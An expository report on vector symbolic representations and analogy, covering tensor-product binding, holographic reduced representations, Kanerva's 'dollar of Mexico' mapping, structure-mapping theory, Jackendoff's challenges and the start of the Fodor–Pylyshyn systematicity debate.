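# Vector symbolic representations, analogy and structured reasoning

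## What analogy demands and why neural networks were thought to lack it

A vector symbolic representation encodes something with parts, such as a sentence or an episode, as one long list of numbers, called a vector. The idea dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s and drew on two traditions, symbolic AI and connectionism (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*). Symbolic AI models thought as rules operating on symbols with explicit parts, as logic and programming languages do. Philosophers call such a system a Classical architecture. Connectionism models thought with networks of simple neuron-like units. The state of such a network at any moment is a pattern of activity across its units, which can be written as a vector.

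Analogy became a test case between the symbolic and neural-network traditions because an analogy depends on how the parts of a situation are related and very little on what the parts are. If a vector can represent those relations, a neural network might reason by analogy without a separate program for handling symbols. Researchers disagree about whether vectors can do this and how much of the work the designers do themselves.

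Plate's *Estimating analogical similarity by dot-products of Holographic Reduced Representations* compares the episode "Spot bit Jane, causing Jane to flee from Spot", adapted from earlier work on analogy, with a handful of others, including the four below. Spot and Fido are dogs, Jane and John are people, Felix is a cat and Mort is a mouse.

| Episode | Same kinds of object? | Same structure? | Usual name |
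|---|---|---|---|
| Fido bit John, causing John to flee from Fido | yes | yes | literal similarity |
| John fled from Fido, causing Fido to bite John | yes | no | surface similarity |
| Felix bit Mort, causing Mort to flee from Felix | no | yes | analogy |
| Mort bit Felix, causing Mort to flee from Felix | no | no | false analogy |

Every episode contains a bite, a flight and a causal relation between them. Surface similarity depends on which kinds of objects and relations occur, while structural similarity depends on how the relations connect to one another and to the objects. In the second row, John and Fido are the same kinds of characters as Jane and Spot, but the flight causes the bite. In the third row, Felix and Mort are different species from Spot and Jane, but the victim runs from the attacker, as Jane does. The last row keeps the causal order of the Spot episode but doesn't match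 its structure, because the biter is the one who runs away.

### The stages of an analogy

The psychologist Dedre Gentner has shaped much of this research. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) counts two situations as analogous when their parts are related in the same way, even if the parts themselves look nothing alike. Using an analogy takes several steps. Someone who hears about Spot and Jane must recall an earlier episode that might help (retrieval), then match the elements of that episode, the base, to those of the new one, the target (mapping). They can then carry knowledge from the base to the target (inference). For example, if Mort hid after running from Felix, perhaps Jane hid too. That conclusion is a guess, and someone still has to check it.

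Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II*, add a step before these, called description, which represents each episode as objects, attributes and relations. This step is easy to overlook, but someone has to decide that the Spot episode consists of a biter, a victim and a cause, and much of the later argument is about who decides.

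When retrieving an analogy, people tend to recall episodes that resemble the present one on the surface, even if they have a structurally better match in memory. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked participants to argue for a course of action in scenarios analogous to films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it did not. When people map one episode onto another, though, structure matters much more. A faithful model of human analogy therefore has to be much more sensitive to surface similarity during retrieval than during mapping.

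### Structure mapping

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed that the rules for interpreting an analogy depend only on the form of what a person knows about the two situations, not on the subject matter. Gentner and Markman (1997) spell out the constraints. Matching relations must have matching arguments, which they call parallel connectivity. If one biting corresponds to another, then biter must correspond to biter and bitten to bitten. Objects must map one to one, so that nothing in one situation has two counterparts in the other. Relations must match, but objects need not look alike. People also prefer analogies that carry over a connected system of relations, such as a chain of causes, to analogies with the same number of isolated matches, a preference Gentner calls the systematicity principle.

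The Structure Mapping Engine, a program from 1986, implements the theory in three stages (Gentner and Forbus, 2025). It first pairs every statement in one episode with every statement of the same kind in the other, along with their arguments, and ignores any contradictions that result. It then gathers mutually consistent pairs into clusters and scores them, favouring deep clusters over shallow ones. Finally, it merges compatible clusters into one or a few overall mappings, and projects onto the target any statement that belongs to the shared system in the base but is missing from the target.

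The Spot episode, written in logical notation as cause(bite(Spot, Jane), flee(Jane, Spot)), illustrates the rules. When it is compared with the episode of Felix and Mort, matching the two bite relations pairs Spot with Felix and Jane with Mort. Matching the two flee relations gives the same pairs, so the causal relations also match and the whole episode aligns. In the false analogy, Mort both bites and flees, so matching the bite relations pairs Spot with Mort, while matching the flee relations pairs Jane with Mort. One-to-one correspondence forbids pairing both Spot and Jane with Mort, so one of the matches must be dropped. The causal relations then can't be matched either, because that requires both matches.

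The episode in which John's flight causes the bite fails for another reason. Its objects line up perfectly, Spot with Fido and Jane with John, but matching the two causes would mean matching a bite with a flight. This leaves two unconnected matches, which rank lower than a connected whole under the systematicity principle.

There is good evidence that people do something like this. *Analogy--Watershed or Waterloo?* (Gentner and Markman, 1992) describes a study by Clement and Gentner in which people read one story about rock-eating creatures called Tams and another about robots that collect data on a planet. Two key facts in the Tams story each had a cause, but only one of those causes matched something in the robot story. When readers then predicted a new fact about the robots, half predicted the fact with the matching cause and 28 percent predicted the other. People who had never read about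 the Tams predicted each fact about 5 percent of the time.

A harder case is the cross-mapping, in which similar objects play different roles. In one example from Plate's set, "Fred bit Rover, causing Rover to flee from Fred", Fred is a person and Rover a dog, so the dog Spot corresponds to a man. Markman and Gentner gave people pairs of drawings with circles that grew steadily in size, arranged so that the largest circle in one drawing was the same size as the middle circle in the other. Asked which circle in the second drawing went with the largest circle in the first, 91 percent picked the one of the same size. A second group rated the similarity of the two drawings first, and 61 percent of that group picked the circle with the same place in the series. The result suggests that comparing two things encourages people to align their structure. It also shows that object similarity still strongly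 influences people's choices, which a model that matched only relations would miss.

Alignment is a form of graph matching, and the computation that graph matching requires in general grows exponentially with the size of the input. To limit this, the engine starts only from identical or nearly identical relations and then merges the resulting matches approximately. The Spot episode has only two objects and three relations, whereas Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017), in *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, report that physics problems in their group's own simulations averaged 32 entities and 87 relations each.

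### The binding problem

Connectionists had two ways to represent an item. In a localist representation, each item has one or a few units of its own. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. With 100 units, five of them active for each item, a localist scheme can represent 20 items and a distributed scheme about 75 million. Distributed representations can also give similar items similar patterns, so what a network learns about one dog partly carries over to another.

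The obvious way for a network to represent several items at once is to add their vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-number vectors, in which "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector even though they mean different things.

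Adding up the vectors for each mention of an object or relation in the table gives the same sum for both Fido episodes, cause + bite + flee + two Fidos + two Johns. The two episodes about Felix and Mort also have identical sums. A plain sum therefore captures surface similarity but not structural similarity, which distinguishes a true analogy from a false one.

The difficulty was known before it was applied to language. Neuroscientists and vision researchers call it the binding problem, the problem of how a network records which features or items go together. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), by Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, gives the example of a network that activates its patterns for red, green, apple and pear. The same activity would result whether the apple was red and the pear green or the other way round.

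One way to represent who bit whom is to give each combination of word and role its own vector, such as one for Spot-as-biter and another for Spot-as-bitten. The number of vectors is then the number of words times the number of roles, and nothing in the scheme records that both vectors represent Spot. Analogy seems to need role-filler independence. A role is a position in a structure, such as the biter, and a filler is whatever occupies it, such as Spot. The filler should keep its identity, and its similarity to Fido, whichever role it occupies. Another proposal is to have units that belong together fire at the same time. Kleyko and colleagues doubt that such timing can handle structures nested several levels deep, and point out that a pattern in time cannot be stored directly in long-term memory.

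The linguist Ray Jackendoff used the sentence "The little star's beside a big star" to argue that neuroscience had underestimated how large this problem is in language. In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler counted roughly 130 items and 160 relations in Jackendoff's analysis of the sentence, from its sounds to its meaning. Listeners assemble all of them in the time it takes to understand the sentence, often in a combination they have never met before. Gayler concludes that a method is implausible if it needs extensive training for each new combination.

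### Why training did not seem to help

The standard neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s were multilayer networks that relied on extensive training by backpropagation. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the correct answer, works out how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. Such a network learns whatever regularities its examples contain, but critics doubted that it could handle items the examples leave out.

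Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, notes that people easily apply rules to new items. Anyone told "if glork then frum" and then "glork" can infer "frum". Anyone who has heard "a rose is a rose" and "a frog is a frog" can finish "a blicket is a ...". Marcus argues that the neural networks popular at the time could not learn to extend universal rules to items outside the space of their training examples.

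For example, suppose a network has one unit for each digit of a four-digit binary number and learns to copy its input to its output, but sees only even numbers, which all end in 0. Backpropagation changes a connection only when the unit feeding it is active, so the connections from the last input digit never change, and the last output unit learns to stay off. Given 1111, the network will probably output 1110, whereas most people would answer 1111. The network has learned about particular units and has nothing that works as a variable, a slot that accepts any filler.

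The argument is strongest when a new item uses a unit that was never active in training. If "blicket" is instead a pattern over units that were all active in training, the network may do better, and how much better depends on the modeller's encoding. Marcus thought that a network might escape the limit if its architecture implemented symbol manipulation, and Gayler quotes him as expecting adequate models to lie in a less explored part of connectionism. Gayler proposes vector symbolic architectures, in which binding is a fixed operation on two vectors and works equally well on a new filler.

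Neural networks have changed a great deal since then. McCoy and colleagues start from the premise that they now excel at language, mathematics and computer code, where symbolic models were once strongest. We cannot assume that earlier conclusions about what backpropagation can learn still hold for these networks. The binding problem remains, however, because a plain sum of vectors does not specify who bit whom, whatever the size of the network. If large networks distinguish the biter from the bitten, their vectors must somehow bind each participant to its role.

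### Watershed or Waterloo

Gentner and Markman's 1992 paper presented the psychology of analogy to neural network researchers. Plate took its title to mean that the ability to deal with analogy would be a "Watershed or Waterloo" for connectionist models. According to the paper, a model must align two situations by their relations and use the alignment to fill in missing facts. It must also read one comparison in more than one way, since people who match the lookalike circle can usually name the other possible match when asked. A network trained always to prefer relations, or always to prefer objects, would not meet this requirement.

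Gentner and Markman did not require a representation to contain explicit symbols. They borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Tim van Gelder. A symbolic expression such as above(circle, triangle) contains its parts, one after another. What van Gelder calls a functionally compositional representation does not contain its parts, but some process can extract them. Gentner and Markman asked whether a network's representations might be "functionally alignable" in a similar sense. They added that if the vectors for two situations were similar to the degree that their structures were similar, a network could detect an analogy by comparing activation vectors, without explicit alignment.

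They knew of no network that behaved this way and doubted that anybody would build one, though they left the possibility open. They were pessimistic because of evidence that geometric models, which treat similarity as closeness in a space, do not fit human judgements. That evidence is weaker against vectors in general than it may seem, because whether closeness between two vectors reflects structure depends on what the vectors encode. In his paper, which opens with their challenge, Plate tries to encode structure in the vectors.

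### Two meanings of systematicity, and three claims to test

The word "systematicity" has two unrelated uses in this debate. In their 1988 attack on connectionism, Fodor and Pylyshyn used it for a property of the capacity for thought: anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Gentner's systematicity principle describes a preference for comparisons whose matches are connected, for example causally, over those whose matches are isolated. A system could have either property without the other. It might represent "Spot bit Jane" and "Jane bit Spot" with equal ease yet judge analogies by counting isolated matches, or it might favour causally connected matches among the few sentences it can represent but be unable to reverse any of them. Because evidence about one property is not evidence about the other, this report always uses the full names "systematicity of thought"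 and "systematicity principle".

The case for vector symbolic representations rests on three claims, and a result can support one of them while leaving the others open.

- **Vectors can hold structure.** A vector for the Spot episode must differ from the vector for its reversal, and some operation must recover from it who bit whom. Algebra and measurements of capacity can settle much of this.
- **Vectors can do analogy.** Storing an episode is not yet comparing it with another. A model has to retrieve suitable episodes, find the correspondences and draw inferences, and, if it is meant as a theory of people, make roughly the mistakes that people make.
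- **They do so without hand-built symbolic machinery.** This is the most contested claim. A vector model can succeed because a designer has already sorted the episode into roles and fillers, and in that case much of the symbolic work took place before the first vector existed.

The objection that representations are built by hand applies to symbolic models as well as vector ones. Gentner and Forbus acknowledge that researchers mostly hand-coded the inputs to the Structure Mapping Engine in its early years, although other programs have mostly supplied them in the past two decades. Plate's encoding of the Spot episode also starts from six roles that he wrote down himself, including the biter, the bitten and the one who flees.

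## How the vector algebra stores and retrieves structure

Adding the vectors for "dog", "bit" and "man" does not record who bit whom. Vector symbolic representations record this by first binding each filler, such as "dog", to its role, such as the biter. Binding combines the two vectors into one, and the bound vectors are then added. Researchers show that this works by defining the vectors and operations and deriving algebraically what can be retrieved, rather than by experiment.

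### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, bound fillers to roles with the outer product, written ⊗. It multiplies every element of the filler vector by every element of the role vector and keeps all the products in a grid, so the entry in row i and column j is the filler's element i times the role's element j. A structure is the sum of its bound pairs:

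structure = (filler 1 ⊗ role 1) + (filler 2 ⊗ role 2) + ...

Suppose Spot is [1, 2], Jane is [3, −1], the role of biter is [1, 0] and the role of bitten is [1, 1]. Each pair then gives a two-by-two grid.

| Structure | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Spot ⊗ biter | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Jane ⊗ bitten | 3, 3 | −1, −1 |
| "Spot bit Jane" (the sum) | 4, 3 | 1, −1 |
| "Jane bit Spot" (built the same way) | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

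The last two grids differ, so the representation distinguishes the sentence from its reversal. The biter can be recovered with an unbinding vector, whose dot product (the sum of the element-by-element products) is 1 with the biter role and 0 with the bitten role. Here the unbinding vector is [1, −1], and its dot products with the rows of "Spot bit Jane" are 4 − 3 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2, which form the vector for Spot. The unbinding vector for the bitten role is [0, 1], and it gives [3, −1], the vector for Jane.

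Smolensky proved that such unbinding vectors exist, and that recovery is exact, whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. At most n role vectors of n elements can be linearly independent. A simpler procedure unbinds with the role vector itself. In the example this gives [4, 1], which is Spot plus Jane, because the two role vectors partly overlap. Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. It vanishes when the role vectors are at right angles and grows as they become more alike.

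Earlier networks mostly gave each role its own bank of units. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven banks of input units, one for each of seven successive letters. In Smolensky's analysis, this is a special case of the tensor product in which each role vector has a single active unit. In the general case, both roles and fillers can be patterns over many units, and every unit in the tensor product can contribute to every role-filler pair.

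The algebra also allows operations on a whole structure at once. For example, the string "cab" can be written as c ⊗ first + a ⊗ second + b ⊗ third. A matrix that turns "second" into "first", "third" into "second" and "first" into zeros will delete the first letter and move the others up. Since the matrix acts only on the roles, it works for any letters, including ones not considered when it was chosen. Smolensky constructed similar matrices for taking apart the branching lists of the programming language Lisp. Marcus found that networks that learned to copy binary digits lacked this kind of generality.

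Tensor products grow with each level of nesting. Combining a filler and a role of n elements each takes n² numbers. In the Spot episode, Spot is the biter in an event that causes another event, so its vector must combine with two roles, which takes n³ numbers. With 1,000 elements per vector, a pair takes a million numbers and a pair inside another role takes a billion. Gayler calls tensor products "thoroughly impractical" for this reason. Theorists still use them when exact recovery matters more than size.

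### Bindings that keep their length

Vector symbolic architectures keep Smolensky's plan but compress the grid to the length of the original vectors. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) compares eleven versions. Three of them matter most for work on analogy.

Plate's holographic reduced representations (HRRs) bind by circular convolution, which adds up the grid along its diagonals and wraps round at the edges. For a filler a and a role b of three elements each, the bound vector c is:

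c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₃b₂ + a₂b₃

c₂ = a₂b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₃b₃

c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₃

All nine products of the outer product appear, grouped into three sums. Unbinding uses a related operation called circular correlation, whose first element is b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + b₃c₃. Substituting the formulas above gives a₁(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²), plus terms in a₂ and a₃ multiplied by mixed products such as b₁b₂. The squares are all positive, and HRRs scale their random elements so that the squares add up to about 1. The mixed products have random signs and tend to cancel, so the result is a₁ plus some noise. Most vectors have an exact inverse, but Schlegel and colleagues note that HRRs use this approximate one because it is more stable when the input is noisy.

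Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes use long strings of random 0s and 1s. Binding is exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two strings differ and 0 where they agree. Addition takes the majority value at each position. Applying exclusive-or with the same string again undoes the binding, so binding and unbinding are the same operation.

Gayler (1998) introduced the multiply-add-permute scheme in *Multiplicative Binding, Representation Operators & Analogy*. It uses strings of +1 and −1 and binds them by multiplying element by element. Suppose Spot is [+1, −1, −1, +1] and the biter role is [−1, −1, +1, +1]. Their product is [−1, +1, −1, +1], which agrees with Spot in two places out of four, no more than chance. Multiplying again by the biter role gives [+1, −1, −1, +1], which is Spot, because each element of the role vector squares to 1. The scheme is equivalent to Kanerva's if 0 becomes +1 and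 1 becomes −1. Both keep only the diagonal of Smolensky's grid. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2026) list two current variants, one that keeps sums as whole numbers and one that rounds them back to +1 or −1.

| Encoding | Binding | Unbinding a single pair | Length of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | outer product | exact, if roles are linearly independent | n² |
| Holographic reduced representation | circular convolution | approximate | n |
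| Binary spatter code | exclusive-or | exact | n |
| Multiply-add-permute | elementwise multiplication | exact | n |

The exactness in the last two rows holds for one pair on its own. In the multiply-add-permute scheme, writing × for elementwise multiplication, "Spot bit Jane" is (biter × Spot) + (bitten × Jane). Multiplying by the biter role gives

Spot + (biter × bitten × Jane).

No procedure completely removes the unwanted second term. The schemes handle it with very long random vectors and a clean-up memory.

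### Similarity and clean-up

*Hyperdimensional Computing* (Kanerva, 2009) explains why long vectors are useful. Two random strings of 10,000 bits almost always differ in close to 5,000 places, so any new random string is about equally unlike every string already in use. A researcher who needs a vector for a new item can therefore draw one at random. Similarity measures, such as the share of matching bits or the angle between two vectors, then sharply separate related vectors from unrelated ones.

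A sum resembles each of the vectors in it, but a bound pair resembles neither of its parts. The unwanted term above, biter × bitten × Jane, therefore looks like random noise. A clean-up memory stores every meaningful vector and returns the one most similar to its input. Given Spot plus noise, it returns Spot, since the noise resembles nothing in the store. A vector's capacity, the number of pairs it can hold before noise causes retrieval errors, depends on its length.

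Clean-up makes the approximate schemes usable, but it also reintroduces a symbolic element, because it replaces each graded result with one entry from a stored list of separate items. It can return only items already in the store, so a newly composed structure must be added before clean-up can recover it as a unit.

These properties bear on role-filler independence, the requirement that Spot remain Spot in every role. Multiplying two vectors by the same role vector leaves the distance between them unchanged, so Spot-as-biter is exactly as similar to Fido-as-biter as Spot is to Fido. Unbinding also returns the same Spot from any role. But Spot-as-biter and Spot-as-bitten are only as similar as the two role vectors, which are usually random and so unrelated. If a model compares "Spot bit Jane" with "Jane bit Spot" directly, without unbinding, the two bound sums will therefore appear unrelated,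 although a person would notice at once that they concern the same dog and girl. To capture this similarity, a designer has to add something to the sums, such as the plain vectors for Spot and Jane.

The strongest result here is that binding works for new fillers. If we multiply a random vector for a new word, "blicket", by the vector for the biter role, we can recover "blicket" from the product, because multiplication treats all vectors alike. Marcus's objection about items outside a network's training examples does not apply, since binding involves no training. The result follows from the algebra, so no experiment is needed to confirm it.

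### Structures inside structures

Because a bound pair has the same length as its parts, it can serve as a filler in turn. The Spot episode becomes a single vector:

cause₁ × (bite + biter × Spot + bitten × Jane) + cause₂ × (flee + fleer × Jane + pursuer × Spot)

Here cause₁ is the role of the causing event and cause₂ is the role of its effect. Multiplying the episode by cause₁ returns the biting event plus noise, and multiplying that result by biter returns Spot plus more noise. Multiplying the episode by cause₁ × biter gives the same answer in one step.

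Elementwise multiplication has a weakness with nesting, however. Multiplying by the same role twice cancels it. Suppose that A caused B, and that this causing in turn caused C. The vector is

cause₁ × (cause₁ × A + cause₂ × B) + cause₂ × C,

which simplifies to A + (cause₁ × cause₂ × B) + (cause₂ × C). Event A now stands in the sum with no role at all. Multiplication also ignores order, so cause₁ × cause₂ cannot show which role lies inside which. Kanerva's remedy is to permute, that is, to shuffle the elements of one vector in a fixed way before binding, which prevents the cancellation and can be undone afterwards by reversing the shuffle. Gayler's 1998 poster says that typical binding systems cannot adequately represent several frames at once or arbitrary nesting, and proposes a further family of operators, called braid, to deal with this. (A frame is a set of role-filler pairs that describe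 one thing.) The general claim that vectors can hold nested structure is correct, but it is correct of particular schemes, and the designer has to choose one with enough operations.

### What is the dollar of Mexico?

The field's standard demonstration of analogy is a question that Kanerva asks: what is the dollar of Mexico? The literal answer is that Mexico has no such thing, yet people readily answer "the peso", because the two currencies play the same part in their countries. The version with three roles, which Schlegel and colleagues work through, starts from two records:

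United States record = (name × USA) + (capital × Washington) + (currency × dollar)

Mexico record = (name × Mexico) + (capital × Mexico City) + (currency × peso)

All the vectors on the right are random strings of +1 and −1. Multiplying the two records produces nine terms, one for each pairing of a term from the first record with a term from the second.

| | name × Mexico | capital × Mexico City | currency × peso |
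|---|---|---|---|
| name × USA | USA × Mexico | name × capital × USA × Mexico City | name × currency × USA × peso |
| capital × Washington | capital × name × Washington × Mexico | Washington × Mexico City | capital × currency × Washington × peso |
| currency × dollar | currency × name × dollar × Mexico | currency × capital × dollar × Mexico City | dollar × peso |

On the diagonal the role vector appears twice and cancels, which leaves three pairs of matching items. In the other six cells two different roles meet, nothing cancels, and the result resembles no stored vector. The product, which Kanerva calls a mapping, is therefore

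(USA × Mexico) + (Washington × Mexico City) + (dollar × peso) + noise.

To find the Mexican counterpart of the dollar, we multiply the mapping by the vector for dollar. The last matched pair becomes dollar × dollar × peso, which is peso because the two dollars cancel. The first two become dollar × USA × Mexico and dollar × Washington × Mexico City, which are noise. The six cross terms are also noise. The dollar cancels in two of them, but what remains, such as currency × name × Mexico, is still unlike any stored vector. The answer is thus peso plus eight noise terms. With vectors of 10,000 elements and no rounding, multiplying the answer element by element with the stored vector for peso and summing gives a score of about 10,000. Any other stored vector typically scores within a few hundred of zero, so clean-up returns peso.

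*Replicating "What's the Dollar of Mexico?" in HyperdimensionalComputing.jl* runs the calculation in software with strings of this length. The two records come out dissimilar, and their product comes out similar to the sum of the three matched pairs. The same mapping gives Mexico City when multiplied by Washington, and dollar when multiplied by peso.

The calculation is elegant but easy to overrate as a model of analogy, because it depends on both records using the same vector for "currency". If the Mexican record had used a separate random vector for "moneda", the two vectors would not have cancelled, and the peso would have remained multiplied by both. A model of analogy is supposed to find the correspondence between the dollar and the peso, but whoever wrote the records had already supplied it by giving them the same role. The multiplication only retrieves it, much as a database matches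 two tables that have the same column headings.

Like vector methods, the Structure Mapping Engine uses shared labels, since it starts by pairing identical or nearly identical relations. It must then find which objects correspond. This step is unnecessary for the two countries, because each role has exactly one filler in each record. Finding a mapping without shared roles is much harder.

The question mentions the dollar and Mexico but not the United States, so someone must also find the American record before applying Kanerva's formula. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (2020) points out that the Mexican record is easy to find, because the question names the country, but that finding the American one "is not trivial". Several countries call their currency the dollar, so a listener needs general knowledge to take the United States as the obvious comparison.

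Whether a single mapping vector works also depends on the kind of binding. Schlegel and colleagues show that multiplying the records fails for HRRs, because binding a role to itself by circular convolution does not cancel it. Two steps are then needed, first unbinding the dollar from the American record to find its role, then unbinding that role from the Mexican record. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* instead binds one record to the inverse of the other.

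Kleyko and colleagues observe that adding and subtracting word embeddings, the vectors that neural networks learn for words, can also solve such four-part analogies. Success on "dollar is to United States as what is to Mexico" is therefore weak evidence for binding in particular. Binding matters when several items in a record could be confused, as Spot and Jane could be.

Kanerva goes further and drops the abstract roles. He suggests that people may understand foreign things through familiar ones, as a child understands other people's mothers through its own. The American record becomes USA + dollar, and the Mexican record becomes (USA × Mexico) + (dollar × peso). Multiplying the Mexican record by dollar gives peso plus noise. This may be closer to how people learn, but the Mexican record already pairs dollar with peso, so the multiplication only retrieves a stored match.

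### Substituting one thing for another

A mapping is a special case of a substitution vector. Multiplying the pair biter × Spot by Spot × Fido replaces Spot with Fido, because the two Spots cancel and leave biter × Fido. This works without locating Spot or identifying its role.

Several substitutions can happen at once. Take the participants of the Spot episode, ignoring the nesting:

(biter × Spot) + (bitten × Jane) + (fleer × Jane) + (pursuer × Spot)

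Multiplying this by (Spot × Fido) + (Jane × John) gives eight terms. Four of them, biter × Fido, bitten × John, fleer × John and pursuer × Fido, together describe the corresponding episode about Fido and John. The other four are noise. Kleyko and colleagues describe this kind of operation as a parallel alternative to the step-by-step search of a conventional program, and say it has no direct counterpart in conventional symbol manipulation. In *Connections, Binding, Unification & Analogical Promiscuity*, Gayler and Wales (1998) go further and propose systematic substitution as the core process of higher cognition.

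Kanerva acknowledges limits to the method. If two records agree on two roles and differ on the third, a substitution vector for the differing item changes it correctly but also multiplies the two pairs that should stay the same, which turns them into noise. A substitution also applies wherever its target occurs, so replacing the Spot who bites while keeping the Spot who pursues requires a more specific operation.

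One of Kanerva's examples turns a substitution into a rule: if x is y's mother and y is z's father, then x is z's grandmother. Each relation has two role vectors, such as mother₁ for the mother and mother₂ for her child, and each statement is the sum of two role vectors, each bound to the person who fills that role. Multiplying the conclusion by the sum of the premises gives a rule vector. Multiplying the rule vector by the sum of "Anna is the mother of Bill" and "Bill is the father of Cid" gives a result that resembles "Anna is the grandmother of Cid" more than any other relation among the three. Without rounding, the result expands to 32 terms, only two of which make up the answer. Since x, y and z are random vectors like those for Anna, Bill and Cid, the rule vector is in effect built from a single example. Adding the vectors from several examples gives a somewhat better rule.

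Kanerva also describes how generalisation from one example, which works in the grandmother case, breaks down when the same relation appears in both the premises and the conclusion, as in "if x is the mother of y and y is a brother of z, then x is the mother of z". Some role-filler pairs then cancel completely, leaving a string of ones in the rule vector, which reproduces whatever it multiplies. When the rule is applied to a, b and c, the result somewhat resembles the correct conclusion, but it resembles the premise "b is a brother of c" more. Whether the rule generalises from one example therefore depends on which relations occur in it.

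Researchers designed the substitution vectors above by hand. Kleyko and colleagues report later work in which such vectors were learned for HRRs from pairs of examples, in one approach by gradient descent. But the examples were already encoded as vectors with the right structure.

### Gayler's replies to Jackendoff

Jackendoff posed four challenges to anyone who wanted to explain language in terms of neurons, and Gayler's paper answers each with the multiply-add-permute scheme.

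The first challenge is the number of bindings, many of them new, in Jackendoff's sentence about the little star and the big star. Gayler replies that a single layer of units can compute an elementwise product in one pass, whether or not the combination is familiar. This answers the objection about speed and novelty, but it does not show that one vector can hold all the items and relations in the sentence.

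The second challenge, which Jackendoff calls the problem of 2, concerns two instances of the same thing. The sentence mentions two stars, but star + star is just twice the vector for star, which does not represent two objects. Binding each star to its size helps, since little × star and big × star are different vectors. But it fails for a little star and a red star, because

(little × star) + (red × star) = (little + red) × star,

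which could equally describe one star that is both little and red. Smolensky had met a similar problem with strings. If roles mark only first and second position, the strings "ab" and "cd" added together are indistinguishable from "ad" and "cb".

Gayler's solution gives each object its own frame, with a vector that identifies it:

frame₁ × (kind × star + size × little)

frame₂ × (kind × star + colour × red)

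The sum of the two keeps littleness with the first star and redness with the second. Gayler suggests computing frame₁ and frame₂ by applying a fixed permutation to the contents of each frame, so no one has to assign the labels by hand. Two frames with identical contents then have identical vectors. Gayler finds this reasonable, but a scene with two little stars of the same kind has the original difficulty again, unless the frames record some difference between them, such as position.

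The third challenge is the problem of variables. A rule of grammar such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase" applies to an unlimited number of phrases. The simplest reply is to treat a role vector as a variable and its filler as the value. Gayler prefers to treat a variable as any part of a structure that a substitution can replace. A system might then store only particular episodes, and rules would emerge as regularities in the possible substitutions among them. Gayler does not test this suggestion.

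Jackendoff's fourth challenge concerns memory. Networks usually hold what they are currently processing as activity in their units and what they have learned as connection strengths. Jackendoff argued that language needs the same structures in both places, and that people can store a new one after a single exposure. Gayler points out that the activity is a vector and the connection strengths are a matrix. In a vector symbolic architecture, both kinds of memory can be vectors of the same length, and storing a new association means adding one vector to a sum. Gayler mentions several ways neurons might make such an addition last, including long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons, but does not model any of them.

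### Who supplies the roles

All of these constructions require someone to have analysed the situation first. In Smolensky's account of networks that learn to map one structure to another, the modeller uses the definition of the tensor product to convert the symbolic inputs and outputs to vectors. He warns that an overly generous representation "may essentially solve the problem in advance". He defends designing representations by hand by arguing that the learning methods of 1990 were too weak to discover representations of sentences, and that someone would still have to explain how any learned representations worked.

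Thirty years later, beim Graben, Huber and colleagues (2020) developed the approach with full mathematical rigour in *Vector symbolic architectures for context-free grammars*. They encode the parse of "the mouse ate cheese" so that each incoming word acts as an operator that turns one partial tree into the next. They specify a grammar of seven rules, a parsing procedure, 13 basis vectors for the symbols and a set of role vectors. They prove that vector operations can reproduce the steps of a symbolic parser exactly, but the analysis of the sentence comes from the grammar and parser they specified beforehand.

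Gayler concedes the corresponding gap in his reply to the first challenge. He writes that a network that fills a fixed template is trivially easy to build, but no architecture available at the time could compose structures freely in response to whatever input arrived. His own research aimed at a memory that would settle into new but valid combinations of familiar items. He thought the same difficulty might explain why so few people used these methods. Training can make up for a crude design in other networks, but with these methods "good performance depends on good design rather than automated training". Since then, as beim Graben and colleagues note, Smolensky and his collaborators have built networks that learn to bind fillers to roles during training, so the split between what is designed and what is learned is no longer fixed.

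## The argument over systematicity

Methods that can encode "John loves Mary" as a vector can also encode "Mary loves John", but this may not explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that only a Classical architecture explains it, and that a network could do so only by implementing one. Smolensky offered tensor products as a counterexample, and philosophers spent much of the next decade debating whether he was right.

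### The dilemma

In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand (1991) points out that anyone who can think of a cup of black coffee can also think of a black cup of coffee, and anyone who can infer "P and Q" from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q". Abilities come in groups that share a structure, and this pattern is too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind ought to explain it.

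A Classical architecture, as Fodor and Pylyshyn define it, has complex representations made of simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Its processes also respond to the form of a representation, so a rule that turns any expression of the form "P and Q" into P works however long P and Q are. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that the parts of an expression literally correspond to physical states of the brain, and that those states cause what happens next.

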